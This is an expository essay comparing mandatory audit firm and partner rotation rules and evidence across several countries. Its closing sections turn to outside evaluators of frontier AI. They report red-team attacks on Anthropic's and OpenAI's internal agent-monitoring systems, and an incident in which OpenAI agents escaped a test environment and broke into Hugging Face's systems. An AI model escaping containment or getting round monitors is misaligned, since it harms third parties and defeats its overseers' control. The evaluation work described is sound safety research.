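The United States considered firm rotation again after GAO's study but has not adopted it. In August 2011, the PCAOB asked for public comment on limiting the number of consecutive years an audit firm could serve a listed company. Choi and colleagues report that legislation to prevent the board from imposing such a limit came before the House of Representatives in July 2013. South Africa's audit regulator published a ten-year limit with a five-year cooling-off period in 2017, and argued that some audit firms had kept the same client for 80 to 114 years. An association of accountants challenged the rule, and five judges of the Supreme Court of Appeal set it aside in *East Rand Member District of Chartered Accountants v Independent Regulatory Board* (2023), two months after it took effect on 1 April 2023. They held that the law allowed the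 regulator to set professional standards but not to restrict which audit firm a company may appoint. They did not decide whether rotation improves audits. *A lost opportunity to reaffirm and strengthen the powers* (Kgwete, 2026) criticizes the judges for not properly considering the regulator's separate power to take steps to protect the public. According to CFO South Africa's *No more MAFR!*, 91% of listed companies had already changed audit firms by the time of the ruling, so researchers can study many actual changes there, unlike in Spain, where the rule never produced any.

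## The European Union's 2014 reform: fees, quality and choice of auditor

The European Union made audit firm rotation compulsory in 2014, four years after South Korea dropped it. Bank failures during the financial crisis had raised doubts about auditors' work, and the European Commission began consulting on audit policy in 2010. The resulting law, *Regulation (EU) No 537/2014* (2014), took effect on 17 June 2016. Its preamble cites both problems that rotation might address: the conflict of interest when a company chooses and pays its own auditor, and the familiarity threat. Lawmakers also wanted to make it easier for companies to change auditor and to give them more firms to choose from. Of the 17 European countries compared in *Implementing mandatory audit firm rotation*, only Italy had previously enforced a limit on how long a company could keep the same audit firm.

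### How the ten years are counted and extended

Article 17 sets the ten-year limit. The count starts with the first financial year the firm audits, and a merger between audit firms does not restart it. If a larger firm takes over an audit firm that has audited a company for six years, the larger firm can audit that company for four more years. If the starting date is unclear, the national regulator decides it.

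Where a country allows the longer limits for tenders and joint audits, the audit committee must still recommend the renewal, the board must propose it and the shareholders must approve it. To get the exceptional extension of up to two years, the company must hold a tender or appoint joint auditors.

Two other provisions help preserve knowledge of the client when auditors change. An audit firm must rotate its senior staff gradually, one person at a time. When the firm itself changes, Article 18 requires the old firm to give its successor access to the detailed reports it wrote for the audit committee in earlier years. But EU law requires firms to keep those reports for only five years, so a successor may see just half of a ten-year history. The reports also don't include what the old team knew but never wrote down.

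Suppose a company whose financial year ends in December appointed an audit firm in 2010, starting with that year's accounts. The table shows how long the firm can stay under different national choices, and when it can return after the four-year cooling-off period.

| National rule | Last accounts the firm may audit | First accounts after its return |
|---|---|---|
| Basic ten-year limit | 2019 | 2024 |
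| Ten years, plus four with joint auditors (Spain) | 2023 | 2028 |
| 20 years with a public tender | 2029 | 2034 |
| 24 years with joint auditors | 2033 | 2038 |

The lead partner must leave within seven years of being appointed, so one who started with the 2010 accounts would hand over after the 2016 accounts. That partner may return after three years if the firm is still the auditor. In a country that lets a firm stay for 20 years, the same person could lead the audits for 2010–2016 and 2020–2026, or 14 of the 20 years. The five-year break in the international ethics code would delay the return by only two more years.

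The regulation phased in firm rotation for engagements already under way, which mattered most to companies with very long-serving auditors. The company in the example reached ten years with its auditor well after the law took effect.

National choices differ even between neighbors. Spain adopted the extension for joint audits but limited it to four years. Portugal at first allowed two four-year terms or three three-year terms, according to Montenegro and colleagues, and since February 2022 has set a maximum of ten years. Italy kept its single nine-year term. A banking group with regulated subsidiaries in all three countries could face three different deadlines.

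### Cheaper first years in Spain

*Implementing mandatory audit firm rotation* examined the fees that companies on Spain's main stock market paid their auditors from 2011 to 2018, using 909 company-years of data. Sixty-five companies changed audit firm, 11 of them twice, for a total of 76 changes. The researchers counted only 13 of these as mandatory, based on their projection of when each company would reach its rotation limit, and all 13 took place in 2017 and 2018.

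| Average for companies that changed audit firm | 2011–14 | 2015–18 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of changes | 25 | 51 |
| Audit fee in the old firm's last year | €1.22 million | €4.60 million |
| Audit fee in the new firm's first year | €0.98 million (−20%) | €3.92 million (−15%) |
| Change in audit fee from the new firm's first year to its second | +11% | +11% |
| Consulting and other fees in the old firm's last year | €321,000 | €749,000 |
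| Consulting and other fees in the new firm's first year | €320,000 (no change) | €271,000 (−64%) |

Before 2015, when companies did not have to rotate auditors, new auditors already charged less than their predecessors. The discount therefore seems to come from competition for new clients. Unlike in Italy, departing auditors did not significantly raise their fees in their final year.

A few very large banks dominate these averages, so the researchers also fitted a statistical model to non-financial companies, allowing for their size, debt and profits. For 2015–18, its coefficients imply a first-year discount of about 45% after a mandatory change of auditor and 27% after a voluntary one. The study concludes that mandatory changes brought larger discounts, but the sample included only 12 of them, and the estimates are so imprecise that the gap could be due to chance. The 45% figure is also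 hard to reconcile with the 15% in the table, so it may reflect other differences between the companies that had to change auditor and the rest.

It is unclear whether the new firms will recover the discount. The average fee rose in the second year, but in the model for 2015–18, fees in the second and third years were still about 25% below normal. Spanish law now requires a company and its auditor to agree the fees for the whole contract before it starts, which should make later increases harder. Italian firms took several years to make up for their discounts, but the Spanish data end in 2018, only a year or two after the first mandatory changes.

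Consulting fees fell more, but these are only the fees that companies paid their own auditor. A company that used to buy tax advice from its auditor may now buy it from another firm, perhaps the auditor it has just replaced. The fall came mainly after voluntary changes of auditor, and in the model the fall after mandatory changes was not significant. The reform also directly limited consulting by auditors, so the fall in fees is weak evidence for rotation.

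### Little evidence on quality

Montenegro and colleagues used share prices in Portugal to examine whether audits improved, which fees alone do not show. Their data covered 433 company-years from 42 listed companies between 2009 and 2020, with 24 mandatory changes of audit firm. One of their measures was a company's market value divided by its book value, which is the assets minus the debts recorded in its accounts. Investors may pay more for the shares if they trust the accounts more.

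The average company was worth 1.56 times its book value. After controls, this ratio was about 1.1 higher in the last year before a mandatory change of audit firm and the first year after it. Mandatory partner rotation had no significant effect. The researchers conclude that investors see firm rotation as improving audits.

An increase from 1.56 to about 2.7 would add more than 70% to the value of the average company, which is too large to be a believable effect of changing auditors. The companies that had to rotate were probably worth more for other reasons. A few extreme valuations could also have produced the result, since one company was at one point worth almost 30 times its book value. The estimates are also statistically weak, and two of those marked as significant at the 10% level are not significant at that level according to the printed standard errors.

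Share prices also moved while lawmakers were still debating. Montenegro and colleagues summarize a study by Horton and colleagues (2018) of nine events between 2010 and 2013 that affected the prospects of a European rotation rule. Investors reacted positively overall, with larger benefits at companies where managers' and shareholders' interests were more likely to conflict. Reid and Carcello (2017) applied a similar method to the American debate of 2011–13 but found that prices fell when rotation became more likely, especially at companies with long-serving auditors. European investors may have been reacting partly to the rest of the reform, because the same package included the limits on consulting. Both studies measure what investors expected from a rule before anyone could see its results.

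Castillo-Merino, Garcia-Blandon and Rodríguez-Pérez (2024), in *Effects of the 2014 European reform on audit activity, the audit outcome*, interviewed 14 audit partners in Spain between November 2019 and January 2020, six from Big 4 firms and eight from smaller international ones. The partners were mostly unconvinced by mandatory firm rotation. Many agreed that a very long relationship could make an auditor less critical, but they blamed routine more than familiarity and thought that rotating the partner and the team would be enough. They also said that a new firm has to work harder to avoid missing errors and cannot charge for all of the extra work, which fits the Spanish fee data. In the partners' experience, companies did not usually exploit a new auditor's ignorance by making more aggressive estimates, though in theory they could.

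These partners had an interest in criticizing the rule, and the researchers found them through personal contacts or the firms. Their opinions are more useful on costs, which they see directly, than on whether audits have improved.

Studies based on company accounts have not found clear benefits either. Castillo-Merino and colleagues cite Cabal-García and colleagues (2019), who found that none of Spain's audit reforms of 2002, 2010 and 2015 significantly changed the quality of financial reports. Montenegro and colleagues cite a 2020 comparison of several European countries that found no significant evidence of worse audits where audit firms had served longer. If long tenure does little harm, limiting it through rotation can prevent little harm. Cameran and Pettinicchio's recent review of the wider literature is consistent with these findings.

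### Too many changes at once

Even a clear improvement in European audits after 2016 would be difficult to credit to rotation, because companies and auditors had to adapt to several new rules together:

- **Consulting.** Article 5 bans an auditor from selling its client many other services, including bookkeeping, payroll and most tax work, although countries may allow some of the tax work. Where an auditor has sold permitted services to a client for three years in a row, Article 4 limits the fees for them to 70% of the average audit fee over those years.
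- **Audit reports.** Auditors must now describe the most serious risks of error in the accounts and how they responded to them. More than half of the partners interviewed in Spain called this the most important change. They said it had added hours without a matching rise in fees.
- **Oversight.** Regulators inspect audits more strictly, and another auditor must review each audit before the firm signs its report. The partners thought that the additional inspections had clearly improved their work, even if they also produced a lot of paperwork.

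Each of these could change the usual measures of audit quality even without rotation. For example, an auditor who expects an inspection may reject a doubtful estimate, which would lower discretionary accruals at both new and existing clients.

Researchers can use timing to separate the effect of rotation from the effects of the other rules, because the other rules reached every company at about the same time, while rotation reached each company when its own limit expired. Suppose that discretionary accruals fell by 0.5% of assets at companies that had to change auditor in 2017, and by 0.4% at companies that did not have to change until 2022. Rotation could then explain only about 0.1 points of the fall. The comparison would still be imperfect, because each company's deadline depended on how long its auditor had already served, and the companies that had to change first may differ from the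 rest in other ways. Many companies also changed auditor before they had to. In Spain, 19 of the 32 changes in 2017 and 2018 were voluntary, and some of those companies probably changed early because of the new law.

Researchers could also compare countries that kept the ten-year limit with countries that allow 20 years. This needs data from many companies over a long period, because a difference appears only once companies in the 20-year countries have kept the same auditor for more than ten years.

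### Large firms replacing each other

The reform was also meant to reduce the Big 4's dominance of large-company audits, but it has not done so in Spain. In the fee study's sample of non-financial listed companies, the Big 4 carried out 94% of audits in 2011–14 and 96% in 2015–18. The increase is too small to attribute to rotation, and the later period includes only the first two years of mandatory changes.

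Partners at smaller firms told Castillo-Merino and colleagues that the rule had led to a "trading card exchange", in which Big 4 firms pass clients to one another. Large companies want an auditor with offices in many countries and a name that investors recognize, and a tenure limit doesn't give smaller firms either. The same article cites studies from Britain, Poland, India and South Africa that link mandatory rotation with greater concentration, which also occurred in Korea. Concentration rises because companies leaving a Big 4 firm rarely consider a smaller one, while some companies leaving a smaller firm switch to a larger one.

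Rotation can still even out the shares of the largest firms. Deloitte had an especially large share of Spain's listed and regulated companies, so it had the most clients to lose. In an invented example, four firms start with 45%, 20%, 20% and 10% of a market and end with 25%, 25%, 25% and 20%. Their combined share is still 95%, but no single firm dominates. This may give companies a slightly better choice among the four, but it doesn't help any other firms.

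Lawmakers had expected joint audits to help smaller firms, since a small firm could share the work with a large one and gain experience. In 2017, only two listed Spanish companies moved to a joint audit. The partners said that coordinating two firms is expensive and that each firm remains exposed to the other's mistakes. Smaller firms have a significant share of the large-company market in France, where joint audits are compulsory.

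### When only one bidder is left

When a company audited by one of the four large firms has to rotate, it can choose from only three others of that size. One partner told Castillo-Merino and colleagues that two of those may also be ruled out, one by a conflict of interest and another because it provides consulting services to the company, so "there is only one left".

The consulting ban explains why. A firm may not provide the banned services from the start of the financial year it audits until it signs the report, and for one type of service the ban also covers the previous year. The rule applies to every member of the firm's international network. If the company in the earlier example needs a new auditor for its 2020 accounts, a firm that runs its payroll must stop by 1 January 2020. A firm that provides the type of service with the longer ban must stop by 1 January 2019. A company that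 starts looking in the autumn of 2019 may already have lost one of its candidates.

How often this happens depends on how many consulting ties companies have. If each of the three remaining large firms had a 40% chance of being ineligible, independently of the others, all three would be ineligible in 6% of cases and exactly one would be eligible in 29%. About a third of companies would therefore have at most one large firm to choose from. Many of these companies would be big international groups, which buy the most consulting and find it hardest to use a smaller auditor.

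An eligible firm may not want the job either. If it earns €600,000 a year in profit from consulting for a company and expects €200,000 from auditing it, it does better to keep the consulting work and stay out of the tender. Big 4 partners said that their firms now plan audit and consulting bids together, and that a firm that loses an audit often tries to sell the former client other services. Those services replace the lost income, but the firm would have to give them up before it could return as auditor.

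A lone bidder can ask for a higher fee and has less reason to promise its best staff. But the client cannot easily threaten to hire another firm, so a shortage of bidders could also make the auditor more independent.

Companies can avoid some of this by deciding two or three years ahead which audit firms to consider, which gives them time to move consulting work to other firms. Smaller firms told the researchers that they had gained consulting work from Big 4 audit clients this way. But keeping two candidates eligible means doing without some of their consulting services for years, a disadvantage of rotation that is not included in audit fees.

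### Would a tender be enough?

Some of the benefits claimed for rotation may come from the tender that precedes it. To win or keep a client, a firm has to explain how it would do the audit, who would lead it and what it would charge. Under Article 16, firms do not compete on price alone, because the company must set its selection criteria in advance and take account of any published inspection findings about the bidders. Its audit committee must recommend at least two firms and give reasons for preferring one. The company may not exclude firms with a small share of the market, and a contract with a lender or anyone else cannot restrict its choice of auditor. Smaller listed companies are exempt from the selection procedure because it could cost them too much.

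Before the reform, Spanish companies paid less after changing auditors when no law required the change, which supports this argument on price. The study measured first-year discounts only at companies that had switched, so it does not show what a company saves when it holds a tender and keeps its old auditor.

A tender also leaves more bidders than rotation does, because the existing auditor can bid. In the earlier example, rotation left about 35% of companies with at most one large firm to choose from. With a tender, this falls to 6%, the share of companies for which all three other large firms are ineligible. Rotation excludes the one large firm certain to have no banned consulting ties, so it reduces competition most where such ties have already made other firms ineligible.

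The case for tenders is weaker on independence, because a current auditor that hopes to win has reason to please the client beforehand. If it wins, nobody from outside has re-examined its earlier work, and the audit committee has relied partly on the views of finance staff who are used to working with it. The European Union treats a tender as a safeguard that can justify ten more years with the same auditor, even though a tender doesn't test whether that auditor has become too trusting, only whether a better or cheaper one is available.

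### Where the rule stands in late 2026

The ten-year limit remains in force. The reform now under discussion concerns who supervises auditors. In September 2025, the EU's financial services commissioner, Maria Luís Albuquerque, announced a consultation on bringing national supervision closer together. In *EU audit supervision reform* (2025), Accountancy Europe, the profession's European federation, called for great care with any change. According to Forvis Mazars' *How could changes in audit supervision impact the audit committee?*, national regulators still differ in their powers to enforce the rules and punish breaches.

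The regulators' committee, the CEAOB, discussed its written response at a meeting in March (CEAOB, 2026). The committee can issue guidelines, such as *Duration of the audit engagement* (CEAOB, 2019), but has no legal authority or budget of its own. Its chairman has proposed turning it into a single European supervisor.

On 10 September 2026, Albuquerque said the Commission would present its plans in the first quarter of 2027, as part of a wider package on banking. The Council and the European Parliament would have to approve any new law. ECO's *Iniciativa de Bruxelas para reformar supervisão das auditoras europeias será conhecida* (2026) describes no change to the rotation rules, but a stronger central supervisor could affect rotation in practice if it took over decisions national regulators now make, such as determining when an engagement began or whether a company may keep its auditor for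 two more years.

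## Rotating people while the organization stays

The Spanish partners who doubted the EU's ten-year limit thought that changing the lead partner and the team would be enough. If they are right, a company could get a fresh view without losing what its audit firm has learned. The United States relies on partner rotation alone. Gipper, Hail and Leuz (2017), in *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation*, trace the American rule to the 1970s, when the accounting profession adopted it after congressional investigations. Lead partners then had to leave after at most seven years and could return after two. Since the reforms that followed Enron's collapse, the lead partner and the review partner, who checks the lead partner's work, have had to leave after five years and stay away for five.

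### What a change of partner costs

Lead partners do only a small part of the audit. Gipper and colleagues used confidential PCAOB data on 3,333 American clients of the six largest audit firms. In 2012–14, the median lead partner spent 293 hours on an audit, and partners' time made up about 4.5% of the total. If a new partner needed a quarter more time in the first year, that would add about 73 hours, or 1% of a median audit of 6,530 hours. New audit firms in Italy worked 17% more hours in their first year, which would be about 1,100 extra hours on an audit of that size.

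Partner rotation adds work for the rest of the audit team as well as for the new partner. Total audit hours were higher in the first two years after a rotation and then fell steadily. Fees dropped in the new partner's first year and recovered later, the same pattern as after a change of firm, but the changes were smaller. In cities where audit firms compete hard for clients, the first-year drop was more than twice as large as elsewhere. Gipper and colleagues suggest that a client's threat to leave is more credible when its partner is changing anyway.

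Audit firms can also have a new partner start learning about the client before the rotation. At larger clients, total partner hours rose in the outgoing partner's last year, and the incoming partner needed no significant extra time in the first year. The researchers interpret this as evidence of "shadowing", in which the successor follows the audit before taking over. At smaller clients they found no shadowing, and new partners worked longer hours in their first year. A competitor that wins the audit can't easily shadow the firm it replaces.

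When rotation loses less knowledge, reporting has to improve less to make up for it. In the earlier worked example, the incumbent's audit quality was 0.56. To match that, a new firm that starts with a detection rate of 0.60 must report 93% of the problems it finds. If a new partner with the old firm's files and staff starts at 0.76, that partner needs to report only 74%. But reporting may also improve less, because the firm still wants next year's fee and the new partner may have to criticize a colleague's work.

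### Italy's two limits

Since 2006, Italy has limited how long audit partners, as well as audit firms, can serve a client. The limit for partners was six years until 2013 and has been seven since, while the limit for firms is nine. Horton, Livne and Pettinicchio (2020), in *Empirical Evidence on Audit Quality Under a Dual Mandatory Auditor Rotation Rule*, studied 227 non-financial listed companies from 2006 to 2012, with 1,100 company-years of data. They identified 150 mandatory changes of partner. In 76, the audit firm changed as well, and in the other 74 it stayed.

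Their statistical model estimates the effect of any change of partner and the additional effect of changing the firm too. Suppose unexplained accruals fall by three points when only the partner changes and by one point when both the partner and the firm change. The model would estimate that changing the partner lowers accruals by three points and that also changing the firm raises them by two.

The three main measures all use absolute size. The figures in points are calculated from the published averages.

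| Measure, as a share of assets | Average | Change with a new partner | Additional change with a new firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal working capital | 10.1% | −36% (3.6 points) | Significant increase |
| Accruals unexplained by cash flow, sales growth and equipment | 3.8% | −26% (1.0 point) | Not significant |
| Growth in unpaid customer bills unexplained by sales | 4.9% | −26% (1.3 points) | Not significant |

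All three measures therefore improved with a new partner, and none improved further with a new firm. The improvement was similar, between 27% and 33%, when the researchers compared each year of change only with the year before.

The Korean results for absolute accruals were hard to interpret because a justified write-down looks the same as manipulation. In Italy, large unexplained accruals, both positive and negative, became less common after a change of partner, so write-downs are unlikely to explain the result. Companies also became less likely to report a small profit, of up to 3% of assets, though this estimate was significant only at the 10% level. A similar measure was one of the three that agreed with inspection results in Aobdia's comparison.

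The main result is large enough to call for caution. Abnormal working capital at the median company was 4.2% of assets, so a fall of 3.6 points would remove nearly all of it. A few companies with extreme figures may account for much of the average effect. Also, 40 of the 150 partner changes happened in 2006, when the new rule removed every partner who had already served for six years or more. Some of those partners may have stayed much longer than the rule now allows, and replacing them may have done more good than a routine change would.

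The results for share prices were less stable. Prices responded more strongly to reported profits in years with a new partner, and less strongly when the firm changed too. Neither difference appeared when the researchers compared the year of change only with the year before.

### Whether partner rotation needs a competitor in waiting

Horton and colleagues offer two explanations for their results. One is that a new partner improves the audit, but a new firm cancels the improvement because it has to learn about the client. In that case, partner rotation alone would be the better rule. The other is that partner rotation works in Italy because a competitor will soon take over the audit.

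A new partner who finds an old mistake may prefer to leave it alone, because correcting it could embarrass the firm and annoy the client. Suppose a correction would cost the firm $200,000 in lost goodwill, and public exposure would cost $500,000. If the firm expects to keep the audit and puts the chance of exposure at 10%, the expected cost of silence is $50,000, so the partner says nothing. If a competitor will take over the audit and the chance rises to 60%, the expected cost of silence is $300,000, so the partner corrects the mistake.

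Italy never had partner rotation without firm rotation, so Horton and colleagues could not test this directly. But they examined 63 forced changes of firm in 1993–2004, before partners had to rotate, and found little sign of better audits, although one measure improved when they pooled the two periods. Under the old rule, they also found some evidence of better accounts in the year before a competitor took over, as Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta had. They found none after 2006, which counts somewhat against the idea that fear of the next firm explains the later results. Pettinicchio's short summary of the study, *Empirical evidence* (2020), leaves open whether Italy still needs firm rotation.

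The two limits together also give the second partner a short term. A partner who starts when the firm is appointed serves for six years, which leaves a successor three before the firm must go. Under the seven-year limit, the successor has two. *Short Horizon for Audit Partner and Audit Quality* examines how such a short horizon affects audits. Like a firm in its last term, a partner with two or three years left has less reason to please the client, but also less reason to learn about it. Many of the partners who produced the improvement that Horton and colleagues found were probably in this position. Their audits may have been stricter as much because the engagement was nearing its end as because the partners were new to the client. If so, the same improvement would not follow where the firm can stay for 20 years.

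Evidence from Spain is less encouraging for both kinds of rotation. Gómez Aguilar, Biedma López and Ruiz Barbadillo (2018), in *El efecto de la rotación de socio en la calidad de la auditoría*, asked whether partner rotation works alone or needs firm rotation as well. They looked at how often auditors issued going-concern opinions for large companies in financial trouble. Changing the partner made no difference, and neither did changing the firm, with or without a change of partner. They concluded that Spain had imposed expensive safeguards with no demonstrated effect on quality.

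The Spanish study used changes in the market that were not necessarily compulsory. As in Korea, some companies may have changed auditor to avoid a warning, which could hide a benefit of forced rotation. Voluntary changes of firm also do not show how a partner behaves when a competitor is certain to take over on a known date.

### Large studies that disagree

The American dataset is far larger than the Italian one. Gipper and colleagues studied 17,903 company-years from 2008 to 2014, with 3,852 changes of partner, 62% of them mandatory. They compared partners in different years of their five-year terms, using measures that included accruals, restatements, going-concern opinions and inspection results from the PCAOB and the audit firms themselves. Audits did not get measurably worse as a partner's term went on, and a new partner brought little improvement. *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit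 Partner Rotation and Tenure*, the published version by Gipper, Hail and Leuz, reached the same conclusion. It covers 2,385 mandatory changes of partner, according to CPA Practice Advisor.

The American study should have been able to detect an effect as large as the Italian one. It could detect a change in discretionary accruals of 0.09% of assets per year of a partner's term. The Italian improvement on a comparable measure was about 1% of assets. Even if such an improvement lasted only for the new partner's first year, it would produce a trend of about 0.2% a year over the term, about twice what the American study could detect.

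Gipper and colleagues suggest that strict oversight in the United States may prevent a decline, or that five years is too short for one to develop. The Italian limit was only a year longer, so term length probably explains little of the difference, except for the long-serving partners whom Italy removed in 2006. American auditors also face more lawsuits than Italian ones and have no fixed date when a competitor takes over. Either factor could contribute to the difference, as could the small number of Italian cases.

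The American result has two exceptions. Counted alone, major findings from the firms' own inspections became about 0.8 percentage points more likely with each year of a partner's term, against an average of 8.8%, but the researchers advise caution because this result was only weakly significant. The clearer exception is that companies announced more restatements in the two years after a partner change. Accounts from those two years did not need correcting more often, which suggests that new partners were finding their predecessors' errors and not adding many of their own. Announcements rose further when the lead and review partners left together, so a fresh view may help more when neither partner approved the previous year's work.

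*Mandatory Audit Partner Rotations and Audit Quality in the United States*, which identified mandatory partner changes by hand from company filings, is less favorable to rotation. It found no material improvement, and some limited evidence that accounts were more likely to need later correction after a change, particularly when the audit firm was itself fairly new to the client. A new partner normally relies on files and colleagues that know the company, and there is less to rely on if the firm arrived only two years ago. Partner rotation may therefore do little harm only where the organization has had time to build up its own knowledge.

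Many partner changes happen before the rotation limit. Gipper and colleagues found more restatements and more deficiencies in PCAOB inspections in the year before an early change that had no obvious reason such as retirement. Audit firms seem to remove some partners because their audits were poor. Counting these changes as mandatory rotations could make rotation appear to cause improvements that came from replacing a weak partner.

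Lennox, Wu and Zhang, researchers in China, found a clearer benefit using a better measure in *Does mandatory rotation of audit partners improve audit quality?* They studied audit adjustments, the corrections that auditors make to a company's draft accounts before publication. Unlike the published accounts, adjustments show what the auditor changed. They found better audits in the years immediately before and after a mandatory rotation. They attribute the earlier improvement to the departing partner's wish to avoid embarrassment when a successor looks at the file.

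That finding weakens the argument that partner rotation works only when the successor is a competitor, because the successor here could be a colleague. In the American data, however, departing lead partners cut their hours in their last two years, and the professional auditors in Winn's experiment also reduced their effort before a change of partner.

Chinese audits have two responsible partners, and Horton and colleagues note that only one of them rotates at a time. The other can pass on what the team knows, so less knowledge is lost. They also cite a study that found no improvement in Taiwan, where both partners must rotate. Two countries are too few to establish that staggered rotation explains the difference, though that explanation would fit what theory predicts about the effort of learning a new client.

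China also shows how a short cooling-off period can weaken partner rotation, since partners there may return after only two years. *Rotate back or not after mandatory audit partner rotation?* found that the old partner was more likely to return to companies that had faced larger audit adjustments just before the two years ended. These companies may have wanted to escape a strict new partner. A new partner who knows that the client may soon get its old partner back also has a reason to be less strict.

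### Why a newcomer may find more

Audit adjustments resemble the violations that safety and hygiene inspectors record. Violations are easier to count than audit quality is to measure, but a new inspector may record more of them for any of several reasons. Suppose Anna inspects a restaurant for the third time and records five violations. The next year Ben inspects it for the first time and records seven.

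Ben may have looked in a storeroom that Anna had stopped checking. Or Anna may have seen all seven problems but left two unrecorded because she trusted the owner to fix them. In the first case, changing inspectors means more problems are detected, and in the second, more of the detected problems are reported. Ben may also be stricter than Anna and record seven violations wherever he goes. If the two exchange restaurants, one owner gets two more violations and the other gets two fewer, but the total is still 12. Rotation would then spread the inspectors' strictness more evenly across restaurants over time without increasing the number of problems found.

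Researchers can account for strictness by comparing each inspector's earlier and later visits. If Ben records seven violations on first visits to restaurants and five on later ones, his general strictness cannot explain the gap. But the owners may have fixed problems after his first visit, in which case any inspector would find fewer violations the next time. It is fairer to compare Ben's second visits with another inspector's first visits to similar restaurants that Ben had inspected once.

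Distinguishing inattention from tolerance is harder, but the kind of violation gives a clue. An inspector who knows the place well might miss a leak behind a refrigerator but is unlikely to overlook a missing license on the wall. If familiar inspectors don't report even obvious violations, they are probably being lenient. Researchers would also need to check whether the newcomer's extra findings are serious, since ten notes about untidy shelves may matter less than one about spoiled meat.

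All these comparisons depend on how managers assign inspectors. If they send new people to restaurants that have had complaints, newcomers will find more violations because those restaurants are worse. Random assignment would solve this, and a fixed timetable helps because nobody chooses when the inspector changes. Gipper and colleagues acknowledge the same problem in auditing, where firms choose partners to suit particular clients, and do not claim their results show cause and effect.

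The Chinese adjustments show better work by departing partners as well as new ones. Fresh attention and a stricter personality could explain a new partner's additional corrections, but not a departing partner's improvement. Part of the benefit of rotation may come from partners knowing that someone else will review their work next.

### Resident inspectors and bank examiners

Some regulators keep staff permanently inside the organizations they supervise. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) discusses these arrangements as models for evaluators working inside AI companies. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear plant. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, keeps examiners on site at institutions with more than $500 billion in assets.

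In these cases only the people can rotate, because the law gives the job to one regulator. A plant cannot dismiss that regulator, so it lacks the power a company has over an auditor that wants to be reappointed. Resident inspectors may still become too familiar with the plant managers they work beside every day, or hope for a job with the company. If a plant has two inspectors, the regulator can replace one at a time and always keep someone who knows the site, much as Chinese audit firms keep one of two partners.

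Charnock and colleagues name nuclear power, banking supervision and auditing as fields that require people to rotate or to observe a cooling-off period before taking certain jobs. Rotation limits how familiar an inspector can become with one site, while a cooling-off period reduces the temptation to please a future employer. The banking law they cite sets a cooling-off period that restricts where certain examiners may work after they leave the regulator, but it does not limit how long an examiner may supervise the same bank.

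Charnock and colleagues cite these rules as precedents but give no measurements of whether inspectors find more problems because of them. A rule that has lasted for decades shows that regulators can operate it and consider the risk worth guarding against, but not that it works. American auditors had been rotating partners since the 1970s, but no one examined the practice across a large sample of listed companies until Gipper and colleagues did about 40 years later. They found little of the benefit that its supporters had expected.

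## Who tests frontier models and what a new evaluator must learn

A nuclear regulator can move a resident inspector to another plant because it employs other people who can inspect reactors. AI testing has a much smaller pool of evaluators. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues wrote that one of the field's most urgent challenges is to increase the number of audit providers quickly without losing quality. A developer that needs a new evaluator cannot choose freely even among existing organizations, because they specialize in different risks.

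### Specialists who cannot replace each other

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, reports in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that few outside organizations can assess frontier models rigorously and securely. People who know a risk well and can also draw out a model's full ability are scarce. The table gives examples of who works on what.

| Risk | Evaluators include | What the work takes |
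|---|---|---|
| Models that do long tasks, including AI research, on their own | METR | Realistic tasks, and records of how long skilled people need for them |
| Scheming, in which a model pursues a hidden aim while seeming to obey | Apollo Research | Tests that tempt a model to deceive, and ways to study its reasoning |
| Poor control of the AI a developer uses internally | METR, Redwood Research | Security skills and knowledge of the developer's systems |
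| Help with biological weapons | SecureBio | Laboratory knowledge and safe handling of dangerous information |
| Help with cyberattacks | UK AI Security Institute | Experience of breaking into real systems |

A specialist in scheming cannot simply take over a biological test. Someone has to judge whether its questions cover the laboratory steps that are hard enough to stop people from making a weapon, or only general microbiology. The scheming specialist could run the test and score the answers without noticing that it measures the wrong thing.

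If 12 organizations tested frontier models, three for each of four risks, a developer that wanted to replace its biosecurity evaluator would have only two candidates. The developer would have none if one candidate lacked secure premises and the other was busy testing a rival's new model. Brundage and colleagues suggest that an organization without all the necessary expertise could subcontract or join a consortium, but that helps only if the specialists it needs are available.

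Evaluators of the same risk may also do different jobs. Buck, a Redwood researcher who writes on the forum LessWrong, separates producing new facts from analyzing evidence. An evaluator produces a fact by testing whether a model can carry out a cyberattack, and analyzes evidence by checking whether a developer's own tests support its claim that the model is safe. Buck thinks the two may take very different skills and doubts that one organization should do both. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Californian non-profit, does both kinds of work.

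### Working inside the developers

Most outside evaluators have tested models remotely, much as a paying customer would. They can see a model's answers, but not how its developer uses or monitors it. Brundage and colleagues placed the best practice of early 2026 at the lowest of their four levels of assurance, where outsiders still rely heavily on what the company tells them.

Charnock and colleagues date the first embedded assessment to March 2026. One METR researcher spent three weeks at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, attacking part of the system that monitors the company's AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks such as writing and running code with little supervision. The researcher found several previously unknown weaknesses, and Anthropic fixed one of them within 24 hours. METR described one weakness as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge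 of Anthropic's infrastructure.

The next case began with an emergency in July, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood went to OpenAI to find out how the agents had behaved, and needed six days on site instead of the two they had planned. They had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries to examine, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. The evaluators could not question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data.

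CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes what appears to be a separate exercise at OpenAI that summer. METR and Redwood, which made the exercise public on 22 October, found several new vulnerabilities in the company's internal systems. OpenAI said it had patched all those that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators had not checked this.

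METR then returned to Anthropic to study how much AI was speeding up the company's own research, and published the results in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI.

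| When in 2026 | Developer | Evaluators | Time | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Anthropic | One METR researcher | Three weeks | Monitoring of internal agents |
| July and August | OpenAI | METR and Redwood | Six days on site | The Hugging Face attack |
| 21 July to 11 August | OpenAI | One researcher each from METR and Redwood | Three weeks | Monitoring and restriction of internal agents |
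| 12 August to 29 October | Anthropic | METR staff equal to about 2.5 full-time people | Eleven weeks | How much AI speeds up AI research |

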